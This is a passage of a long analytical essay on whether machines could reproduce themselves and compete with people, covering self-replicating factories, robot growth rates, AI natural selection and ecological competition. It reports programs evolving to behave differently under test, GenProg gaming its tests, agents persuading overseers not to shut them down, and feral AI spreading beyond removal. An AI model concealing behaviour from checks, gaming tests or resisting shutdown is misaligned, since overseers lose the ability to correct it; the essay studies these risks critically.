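People make the processors that software runs on. To fully satisfy the reproduction premise, machines would have to make their own hardware, build the equipment that produces it, and generate the power to run it all. Butler thought this possible only in the very remote future. Mathematicians and engineers have since worked out much of what it would involve.

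### Von Neumann's constructor

According to one old argument, no machine could build a complete copy of itself. It would need a description of itself to work from, and because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way out in the 1940s. His machine has four parts:

1. a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies;
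2. a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
3. a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
4. a description of the constructor, copier and controller, on something like a tape.

The controller first has the constructor read the tape and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the tape and gives the duplicate to the new machine, which can now do the same. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, following it as instructions for making proteins and copying it for the next cell.

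Von Neumann first imagined a self-reproducing machine in a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how the machine would pick up a part, check whether it was the one its instruction tape called for, and throw it back if not. Von Neumann later gave a formal demonstration on a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and responds only to its four neighbours.

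That answers the logical objection, but the machine still doesn't have to make any of its parts, because the sea supplies them. Von Neumann knew that he could make the problem trivial by choosing complicated enough parts. In an example from Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Palisade's agents had similar help, because the researchers had already provided the computers.

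### A factory that copies itself

A 1980 NASA summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposed a factory on the Moon that would make its own parts instead of relying on supplied ones. The initial "seed" factory would weigh 100 tons, roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Robots would pave a site and dig up lunar soil. Chemical plants would separate the soil into useful materials, other machines would cast and cut parts from them, and assembly robots would put the parts together under a roof of solar cells. The factory would make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one copy. If every copy did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, including one year of setup. The study describes its figures as crude estimates, meant to show that the idea is feasible in principle.

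Whether such a factory could copy itself depends on its closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can produce. It also needs closure of information, meaning that it can direct the work without outside instructions. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that a fully closed factory must make both its components and the tools that make them.

The list of parts that a self-sufficient factory must make could grow without end. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of parts, and the machines needed to make them contain 500 new kinds. If making those adds another 250, then 125, and so on, the total approaches 2,000. If each round adds 95% as many new kinds as the one before, the total approaches 20,000. If each round adds at least as many as the last, the list never ends and no factory can be big enough. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that the list must end somewhere, because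 the world's industry already makes all of its own machines. But that industry includes human workers, and they concede that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

The last few percent of the factory's materials require the most lunar soil to produce. For its simplest design, which uses 18 chemical elements, the study calculates that the factory would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of its own mass to supply all of its own materials. A factory with the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms. Yet both designs pass 90% with between 2 and 14 kilograms. The study therefore suggests that it may be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

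### Why 99% is not nearly independent

A 100-ton factory that could make 99% of its own mass would still need one ton of imports for each copy, so going from one factory to 1,024 would take 1,023 tons. If the imports stopped, the factories couldn't complete any more copies, and the existing ones would work only until they needed a replacement for something they couldn't make. The share of its mass that a machine can make is therefore a poor guide to its independence, since a robot won't run without its main chip, which may weigh a few grams.

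Chips are also the hardest part to make. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, also about the Moon, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) say that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure because chipmaking requires heavy, sophisticated equipment that would take up much of the industry's resources. Importing chips works at first, but the cost grows with the industry. Metzger and colleagues estimate that even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

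Their solution is to develop the lunar industry in stages. It would first import whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then only the chips. In its fourth generation it would build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but it wouldn't make its own chips until the fifth. They assume, without deriving it from their model, that after another couple of decades of improvement robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

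On Earth, shipping chips to a factory costs very little, so a company that wanted to make more robots would have no reason to build a chip plant beside every robot factory. Buying chips from outside is cheap and efficient as long as the supplier is willing to sell them. Depending on that supplier would matter mainly to machines that wanted to manage without people, and to people who wanted to prevent that.

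### Who does the work now

A machine population on Earth would need a whole supply chain. No single firm or country runs all of it today, and people still work at every step.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Plan the mine, handle explosives, maintain the trucks |
| Refining | Control systems regulate furnaces and chemical plants | Watch for faults, carry out maintenance |
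| Chipmaking | Automatic carriers move silicon wafers between tools | Develop the process, install and service the tools |
| Power | Software balances supply and demand from moment to moment | Build plants, repair lines and transformers |
| Assembly | Robot arms weld and paint car bodies | Fit wiring, trim and other flexible or awkward parts |
| Transport | Autopilots steer ships, and some trucks drive themselves | Crew ships, drive most trucks, load mixed cargo |
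| Repair | Sensors give warning of some failures | Find the cause, reach the broken part, replace it |

Repair is probably the furthest from full automation, because a factory robot can repeat the same weld thousands of times, but breakdowns are rarely exactly alike. Repair is also needed at every other step.

Chip factories are already highly automated, but they depend on very few suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, using parts from many other specialised firms. A machine population would have to reproduce that whole network or keep trading with it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) contrasts chips with the precision gearboxes in robot joints, which need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without a clean room.

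Machines that controlled six of the seven steps would still depend on whoever did the seventh, though they might be able to pay for that work. Davidson and MacAskill divide a future "industrial explosion" into phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the earliest phase, AI directs human labour, and autonomous replicators come later. Machines in that early phase would not yet satisfy the reproduction premise, but their numbers could already be growing fast.

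### Five million robots

The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives the federation's more exact figures of about 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 new installations. The total rose by about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 older robots must have gone out of service. China installed 59% of the new robots. The federation expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

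Most of these machines are nothing like the robots in the prediction. A typical one is an arm fixed to a factory floor, so it can't move to another building or construct one. Humanoid robots are closer to the popular idea, but there are far fewer of them. The federation first counted them for 2025, when companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use. Many buyers wanted them to produce training data for AI, and carmakers that tried them usually had fewer than ten each.

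Denain and Rivière put total humanoid production in 2025 at about 16,000. Their higher figure probably includes machines for research and marketing, which they say account for most of the demand because humanoids can't yet do much useful work. They find that production has been doubling every six months. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to DCNews.

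Extending the six-month doubling trend very far would be a mistake. At that rate, production would grow from 16,000 a year to more than 8 billion in nine and a half years. Denain and Rivière consider the trend anomalous because doubling a few thousand sales is much easier than doubling half a million.

Whether humanoids become useful depends more on control than on strength. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but somebody had to program every motion in advance. With a person at the controls, machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have performed surgery. Binder concludes that a sufficiently capable AI could do the same work with much the same machinery. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras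 and simple grippers.

This is good evidence that the bodies are adequate for many jobs, but weaker evidence that robots can do those jobs all day without supervision, because a demonstration shows a robot at its best and a factory depends on how often it fails. A robot that performs one operation a minute with 99.9% accuracy will make a mistake about every 17 hours. This hardly matters if the robot can recover by itself, but if it can't, five million such robots working around the clock would need human help about seven million times a day. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes humanoids as under pressure to prove their efficiency in real workplaces.

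### Eleven doublings

There are about 8.3 billion people, or roughly 1,630 for every industrial robot. Since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024 and 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048, robots would have to double between ten and eleven times to catch up. The exact figure is

log<sub>2</sub>(8.3 billion ÷ 5.08 million) ≈ 10.7.

How long this takes depends almost entirely on the rate of growth, if we hold the human population constant.

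| Growth in the number of robots | Years until they outnumber people |
|---|---|
| 7% a year | 109 |
| 9% a year, as in 2025 | 86 |
| Doubling every three years | 32 |
| Doubling every two years | 21 |
| Doubling every year | 11 |

The starting number of robots matters much less than the growth rate. If there were twice as many robots today, they would outnumber people only one doubling sooner, which is eight years at the present rate and one year at the fastest. The prediction that robots will soon outnumber people therefore depends mainly on growth, and the present total lends it little support.

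Recent growth is closer to the top of the table. The federation says the total has more than doubled in seven years, an average growth of a little over 10% a year. Its forecast for new installations between 2026 and 2029 works out to growth of about 7% a year.

Factories would also have to keep replacing worn-out robots. If each robot lasted ten years, maintaining a population of 8.3 billion would require 830 million new ones a year, about nine times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now.

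### The case for very fast growth

Binder thinks the economy could come close to doubling every year once AGI can do people's work at a competitive cost. His evidence is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. He uses these data to model an economy whose workers are robots, and applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which it could grow.

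A simple case shows why the rate could be so high. Suppose 100 machines can make 110 new ones in a year, while 10 of the old ones wear out. The next year there are 200. Today this would be pointless, because nobody would be available to operate the second hundred. If the machines include robot workers, the factory makes its own operators and can go on doubling. If people take half of the output for themselves, the number of machines grows from 100 to 145 in the first year and doubles in about 22 months. Binder's much more detailed calculation gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

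He also finds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference to the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week, along with the limits that natural resources would impose. If their number doubled every week, robots would outnumber people in eleven weeks. Even at 50 kilograms each, the robots made in the eleventh week would weigh about 200 million tonnes, more than five times what the world's steelworks now produce in a week, so growth at that speed would need an industry very different from today's.

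Binder's estimate has the advantage of using data from real industries. But the tables record purchases in dollars, and even 402 industries are few compared with the number of distinct products in an economy. An entry for machinery can combine a lithography system that only one company makes with equipment that hundreds make. An economy might have plenty of machinery overall and still have to wait for that one company. Binder thinks the entries are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely, which is plausible for steel or electricity but less so for advanced chips.

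Another objection is that some jobs may resist automation. Binder replies that people freed from all the other jobs could do them. If humans still had to perform one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and he expects that by then someone would have automated the remaining tasks. This is a good answer to an economist who doubts that growth could be fast, but it concedes something important about the reproduction premise. The machines would still depend on human labour throughout that expansion, which could include more than four doublings.

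### What slows the first few years

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already fully automated. He thinks the necessary AI does not exist yet, and he expects full automation to take several years once it does. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions annually within a few years.

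Denain and Rivière study these early years more closely. They suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 because robots suddenly become useful, while ordinary human engineers and workers still run the factories. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require factories with about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest plants, 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to work in them.

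Gearboxes would be the scarcest components. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and the current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else bought any. Elon Musk has said that almost all the components of Tesla's Optimus humanoid are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

Denain and Rivière think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These would be enormous increases, but even at 10 million a year, making one humanoid for every person would take 830 years. Doing so within decades would require production to keep doubling long after 2030.

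Production has grown suddenly before. American production of fighter planes was rising by 25% a year before the Second World War made it a priority, and then it nearly tripled each year for as long as the demand lasted. Robot production could outpace this because robots can help build more robots. Denain and Rivière leave this effect out of their figures but expect it to shorten the timetable once the first large waves of capable robots are at work. Their estimate is therefore compatible with Binder's, since theirs covers the period when people build the robots and his covers the period when robots build them.

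### More robots than people, built by people

Robots could outnumber people even if people built every one of them. Industrial robots are only a small share of the robots people already make. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories produced 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. If current trends in production continued, there would be roughly a billion robots of all kinds in 2031. About three more doublings, at one every three or four years, would bring the number above the human population in the early 2040s.

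The prediction would be true in its weakest sense if vacuum cleaners outnumbered people, as electric motors already do. None of these machines could make its own replacement battery. More capable robots could also become very numerous if companies kept ordering them and human workers kept the mines and chip plants running. Their numbers would then depend on how many people wanted to buy, and production would fall with demand, as it does for cars.

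## Whether natural selection would make machines selfish

Robots that people order and pay for can multiply only as fast as people want them to. If machines reproduced on their own, natural selection could act on them and might give them the hostile motive that intelligence alone does not. LeCun and Zador argue that machines have no drive to dominate because they have no evolutionary past, but machines that reproduced for long enough would acquire such a past.

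### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection does not need flesh or DNA. The most influential definition comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who published it in 1970. As Boudry and Friederich report it, selection takes place in any population that meets three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their form, workings or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
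3. Heredity: the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

Suppose that a large population of AI agents meets these conditions. One agent in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others do, and every copy inherits it. At first there are 999 ordinary agents for each agent with the variant, and the ratio shifts by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The variant reaches half the population when

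1.1<sup>*t*</sup> = 999, so *t* = ln 999 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 72 generations.

A variant that started ten times rarer would need only 24 more generations, but one with an advantage of 1% would need almost 700 in total. How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. Palisade's chain of copies took about an hour per generation, and at that pace 72 generations would take three days. If a generation meant a new commercial model every four months, 72 generations would take 24 years.

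The calculation is the same whatever gives the variant its advantage, whether customers find it more helpful or administrators fail to notice it. We can infer from Lewontin's conditions that a population will change, but not whether the change will be bad for people.

### Competition and weak constraints

The best-known argument that natural selection among machines would be bad comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to run many different agents and copy whichever do best. He thinks the most successful will be selfish, in the sense that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, even if no designer intends this.

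Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. It may seldom do so, but it will do better when breaking the law would be profitable. Its owner then gains business, and other companies copy the design. Hendrycks concludes that building some safe machines would not be enough, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

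Hendrycks expects people to give such agents more and more authority. An agent that has produced good advertisements for a year gets to plan a whole campaign, and later agents get bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that persuade their overseers not to switch them off stay in use longer. Once AI systems develop their own successors, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. He presents this story as speculative.

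Animals help one another mostly when they are related or when the favour is likely to be returned. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would hold for machines superior to people in every kind of thinking. People would not be related to the machines and might have little to offer in return.

The example of the two companies leaves out the cost of getting caught. An agent that lies to customers may lose its owner more business than it wins. Weak constraints are an advantage only where cheating is hard to detect or the resulting claims are cheap to settle, which is probably true of only some markets.

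### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development might satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think those conditions are too easy to meet. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals pass on their traits accurately but not perfectly, small changes have small effects, and success depends more on an individual's traits than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink but don't clearly have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

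AI systems differ from the clear cases of natural selection in the source of their mutations. Cells repair most of their copying errors, but up to about one DNA unit in ten billion still changes per generation, which gives selection a steady supply of small accidental changes. Computers can check a copied file against the original, so Palisade's chain of copies could have continued for a long time without producing a new variant. Most variation would have to come from people or programs making deliberate changes. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say which source he expects, or whether the changes would be small or large.

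Developers also borrow from their rivals, so an advantage in one line of systems soon spreads to the others and leaves smaller differences between them for selection to act on.

The difference that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is that engineers can partly predict what a change will do. People can also steer evolution by choosing which variants to make and which to keep, and the second choice has more influence on the result. Someone who makes changes at random but keeps only the obedient machines will still end up with obedient machines.

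### Domesticated machines

Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich argue that AI meets this standard. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

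Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but they think the distinction determines what kind of machine to expect.

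A domesticated machine isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop an AI system to kill. But in those cases the danger comes from what the breeder or the army wants.

Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves companies no real choice about what to breed. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation, where competition has coincided with greater safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also argue that nuclear power became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted the opposite. They admit that a general AI system could fail in far more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand much less of its inner workings. But breeders knew nothing of genes for thousands of years and still chose deliberately which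 traits to breed.

Another difference, which seems to me more serious, is that airline passengers are on the plane and so have every reason to choose a safe airline, whereas the tenants who suffer from a landlord's rent-setting agent are not its customers. Competition will make AI safer for the people who buy it, but protecting everyone else depends on regulation and liability, which Boudry and Friederich also count among the pressures that made the older technologies safer.

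They acknowledge a limit to their argument. Domestic animals "go feral" when they regain control of their own breeding, and AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would do the same. If those systems also varied and competed for computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent machines might prefer to plan their own evolution than leave it to blind selection. That would avoid a Darwinian contest, but what happened to people would then depend on those machines' goals.

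### Programs that evaded their experimenters

A clever machine might notice which traits its breeders reject and hide them. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument close to circular, because a machine would already need to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. But experiments in digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer, suggest how such hiding might evolve without prior selfishness.

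Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories from researchers in this field. In one, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with a high mutation rate. To study that effect alone, he wanted to prevent the programs from getting faster at copying. His system paused at every mutation, tested the mutant in isolation, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

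Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the isolated test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use the same random mix as the normal environment, but the programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

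These programs had no motives and did not know Ofria existed. Those that happened to behave differently in the test survived and passed the difference on to their descendants. Selection can therefore produce concealment without any intent to conceal. But Boudry and Friederich also say that deception would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and responding. Ofria did notice, and he eventually won, though he could inspect every program and its ancestry.

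People can also get a bad result when they control all the breeding. GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding the variants that pass the most tests. When researchers used it on a sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because no number in it was out of order. In another experiment, a variant deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that variant and its rivals. When the researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that stayed idle forever. The researchers fixed each problem by changing the test or banning the behaviour, which a breeder can do only after noticing that something is wrong.

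In the 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs competed for memory and processor time. No one set them a goal, and the only pressure, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, was to copy quickly. Shorter programs took over because they had less to copy, and some programs became parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that the parasites then acquired parasites of their own, other programs became immune, and some cooperated. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala (2026) found that spontaneous copying changes how programs evolve to solve problems, and that the problems influence how the programs copy themselves.

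Tierra is good evidence that cheating needs neither intelligence nor malice. But its programs were tiny and ran for many generations in an environment built for them. A language model has billions of parameters and needs expensive hardware, so the same process would be much slower and easier to interrupt.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on this danger in the journal *PNAS*. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread according to their success in an open environment,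 and human control erodes. GenProg fits the breeder scenario and Tierra the ecosystem scenario, although Tierra was confined to its computer.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a distinction close to Boudry and Friederich's between domestic and feral machines, but find it much less reassuring. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't make them harder to control, whereas developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which makes them better at deceiving their breeders. They also think dangerous evolution could start well below human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that machines with bodies could do serious harm with only the intelligence of an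 animal, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. But a chess program never faces a task in which deceiving a person would help it, whereas an agent that handles email and money might face one every day.

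Another dispute is over who does the breeding. Users can change open-weight models and pass them on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this resembles ecology more than farming, because a company may select for docility while social platforms select for the ability to attract attention and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that these are all human breeders. Medieval farmers had no central plan either, and their different aims produced many kinds of crops and dogs.

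He is right that when a scammer improves a program, the selection is not blind. But the scammer would select for programs that get past filters and survive attempts to remove them. Programs would need these same traits to survive on their own, so human selection could prepare them to do so.

The authors also see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. This system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the result is better at programming. But Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. That makes it a breeder scenario for now, with the same weakness as GenProg, since the agents only have to do well on the tests.

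Boudry published a short version of his criticism in *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite two experiments as evidence that AI systems can already replicate. In one of these, Palisade's researchers had told the agents to make copies, so it shows an ability to replicate but not a tendency to do so. Müller and colleagues say that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but they worry that it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

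They would rather not wait for better evidence. They write that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that caution can also do harm. During the pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, though COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might be an exception.

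Boudry also denies that present models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wings help it leave more offspring, but no model, he argues, leaves more copies because it misled somebody. That isn't quite true in a market. If users like flattering falsehoods and companies keep the models users like, whether a model is kept depends partly on how well it misleads. Boudry's better point is that laboratories retrain models when they notice such behaviour.

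The practical disagreement is smaller than it seems from the argument, because Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

### What removal selects for

People who found a harmful variant spreading would try to delete it. The variant in the earlier example multiplies by 1.1 each generation relative to ordinary agents, so to reverse its spread they would have to remove more than

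1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 9.1%

of its copies each generation. If they removed 20%, the remaining copies would multiply by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the variant would lose half its numbers in between five and six generations.

If a few copies inherit a change that makes them harder to detect, so that the search removes only 5% of them, they multiply by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per generation and keep spreading. The search has then made hiding the most valuable trait, because it gives these copies an advantage of 1.045/0.88, or about 19% per generation, over the copies that are easy to find. That is nearly twice the advantage the original variant had over ordinary agents.

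Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotics, which promote resistance in the bacteria they fail to kill. They therefore want absolute and complete centralised human control over AI reproduction. But it would be enough to remove every variant, including those nobody has discovered yet, faster than it multiplies. If people doubled their effort and removed 40% of the visible copies and 10% of the hidden ones, hiding would be an even greater advantage, but the number of hidden copies would also fall, by 1% per generation.

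Living things are hard to eradicate. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, notes that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. Boudry thinks feral AI would probably be very hard to stamp out completely, but he expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than a final victory for the machines. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison is less reassuring for machines that could do without people, since a parasite usually dies with its host. Boudry mentions an exception, the large Ice Age animals that humans hunted to extinction, and replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI working for people.

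Escaped machines might keep some of the docility that people gave them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, says that domestication can leave a species poorly suited to the wild, though many have returned to it. But any reluctance machines had to copy themselves would disappear very quickly, because a model that refuses to do so leaves no copies, and any inherited tendency to copy more readily would spread from the first generation.

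### Signs of a move into the wild

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until somebody makes it measurable. They would have them check five things about an AI system:

1. whether it can start new copies by itself;
2. whether prompts, memories, tools or other changes persist from one copy to the next;
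3. whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code;
4. what makes some versions more successful than others;
5. what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers and robots.

They also want developers to record each system's ancestry, give every variant a revocable signature, and prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves.

These checks would show whether a system could evolve, but a breeder's system might pass all five. The Darwin Gödel Machine already produces new versions of itself, passes changes on to them and selects among them. An investigator would also need to know who controls each step to tell the two scenarios apart.

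| Evidence | Breeder scenario | Ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| New copies | A person or company starts them and can stop them | Existing copies start them, and nobody has a full list |
| Computers | The owners know what they are running | The copies rent or steal what they need |
| Inherited changes | Developers or users can accept or reject them | Copies change themselves and pass the changes on |
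| Successful variants | They satisfy buyers or pass tests | They copy fastest or survive removal |
| Loss of human support | Numbers fall | Numbers hold steady or recover |

No single row would be enough. One escaped copy that never changed would be like an ordinary computer virus, and a criminal could run a large network of stolen computers while still making all the decisions. The last row would be the strongest evidence. If police arrested the criminal but the programs kept spreading, and the versions found a month later were harder to remove because of traits they had inherited, blind selection would be the best explanation.

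The evidence up to late 2026 falls well short of this. Agents have copied themselves in tests, and in Anthropic's experiment the copies inherited notes that made later attempts more successful, a useful form of heredity. But researchers set up those tests and supplied the computers. None of the studies in the *PNAS* exchange describes a population of AI systems that supports itself outside such tests and changes through inheritance.

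### One individual instead of two

Separate lines of descent sometimes merge instead of competing. The cells of animals and plants descend from a merger between microbes that once reproduced independently. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) asks whether people and AI could likewise become parts of one evolving individual, and describes three ways this might begin.

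In the first scenario, AI systems persist without reproducing, absorb improvements through retraining, and change the conditions in which people live and have children. Rainey thinks present language models broadly fit this description, which suggests they are further from Darwinian evolution than Hendrycks supposes. In the second scenario, AI systems form their own lines of descent and enter partnerships with people. The partners' interests could then diverge, and the partners would need some way to punish cheating.

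The third is the closest to a true merger, because people would pass AI on to their children as part of their upbringing. In Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, each person would have an AI device that affected how well they survived and reproduced, and parents would copy its contents to their children's devices. Selection could then favour some combinations of person and device over others. The paper describes this as imminently realizable, but selection would be slow. At 25 to 30 years per human generation, the 72 generations in the example would take about two thousand years. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even if such a pair counted as one individual in evolution, it would need further organisation to count as one mind.

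Part of an individual can also come to harm it. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer. One such tumour began in the cells of a single dog and has since spread from dog to dog, evolving as a separate line. A similar disease affects Tasmanian devils.

People could lose their independence even in a successful merger, because the parts of a new individual normally give up much of their autonomy to the whole. Rainey considers a society whose institutions allowed people to reproduce only together with particular AI systems. People there might be as numerous as ever, but they would have lost control over when they breed, as cattle have.

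## When machines and people would compete for the same resources

Selfish machines would reduce the number of people or make them poorer only if the machines used or took things that people need. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition between living things for about a century, and economists have studied a version in which the competitors buy and sell.

### Competitive exclusion

In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, together, adding fresh water every day and supplying a constant flow of food. *P. caudatum* did better at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and eventually drove it extinct by consuming the food they shared, without either species attacking the other.

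The competitive exclusion principle generalises this result. Two species that depend on the same limited resource can't both persist at steady numbers, because even a slight advantage lets one eventually displace the other.

Exclusion is much less common in nature than in the laboratory. Gause himself kept *P. caudatum* alive by changing the food and water. Many species of plankton share small areas of open sea, although nearly all of them live on sunlight and the same few minerals. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) states the principle for species whose niches, or ways of living, overlap completely. Species that share only part of their food may both survive. People and machines don't have identical niches, since robots don't eat, so the outcome depends on how much their needs overlap.

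### The competition equations

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations make this more exact, using two quantities. The carrying capacity, K, is the largest population the environment can support indefinitely without the competitor. The competition coefficient is the number of places in one population's carrying capacity that each member of the other population takes up.

Let P be the number of people and M the number of machines, both in billions. Let *a* be the places that each machine costs people, and *b* the places that each person costs the machines. Then

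dP/dt = r<sub>P</sub> P × [1 − (P + *a*M) / K<sub>P</sub>]

dM/dt = r<sub>M</sub> M × [1 − (M + *b*P) / K<sub>M</sub>]

where each *r* is the rate at which a population would grow if it had unlimited room. The part in square brackets is the share of places still free. The human population grows while P + *a*M is below K<sub>P</sub> and shrinks when it is above.

Suppose that the Earth could support 10 billion people without machines, or 100 billion machines without people. Each person costs the machines one place, and each machine costs people 0.05 of a place, so 20 machines use as much of what people need as one extra person would. These figures are only an illustration. The two populations stop changing when

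P + 0.05M = 10 and M + P = 100,

which gives P = 5 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3 and M ≈ 94.7. Both persist, though there are far fewer people than there would be without machines.

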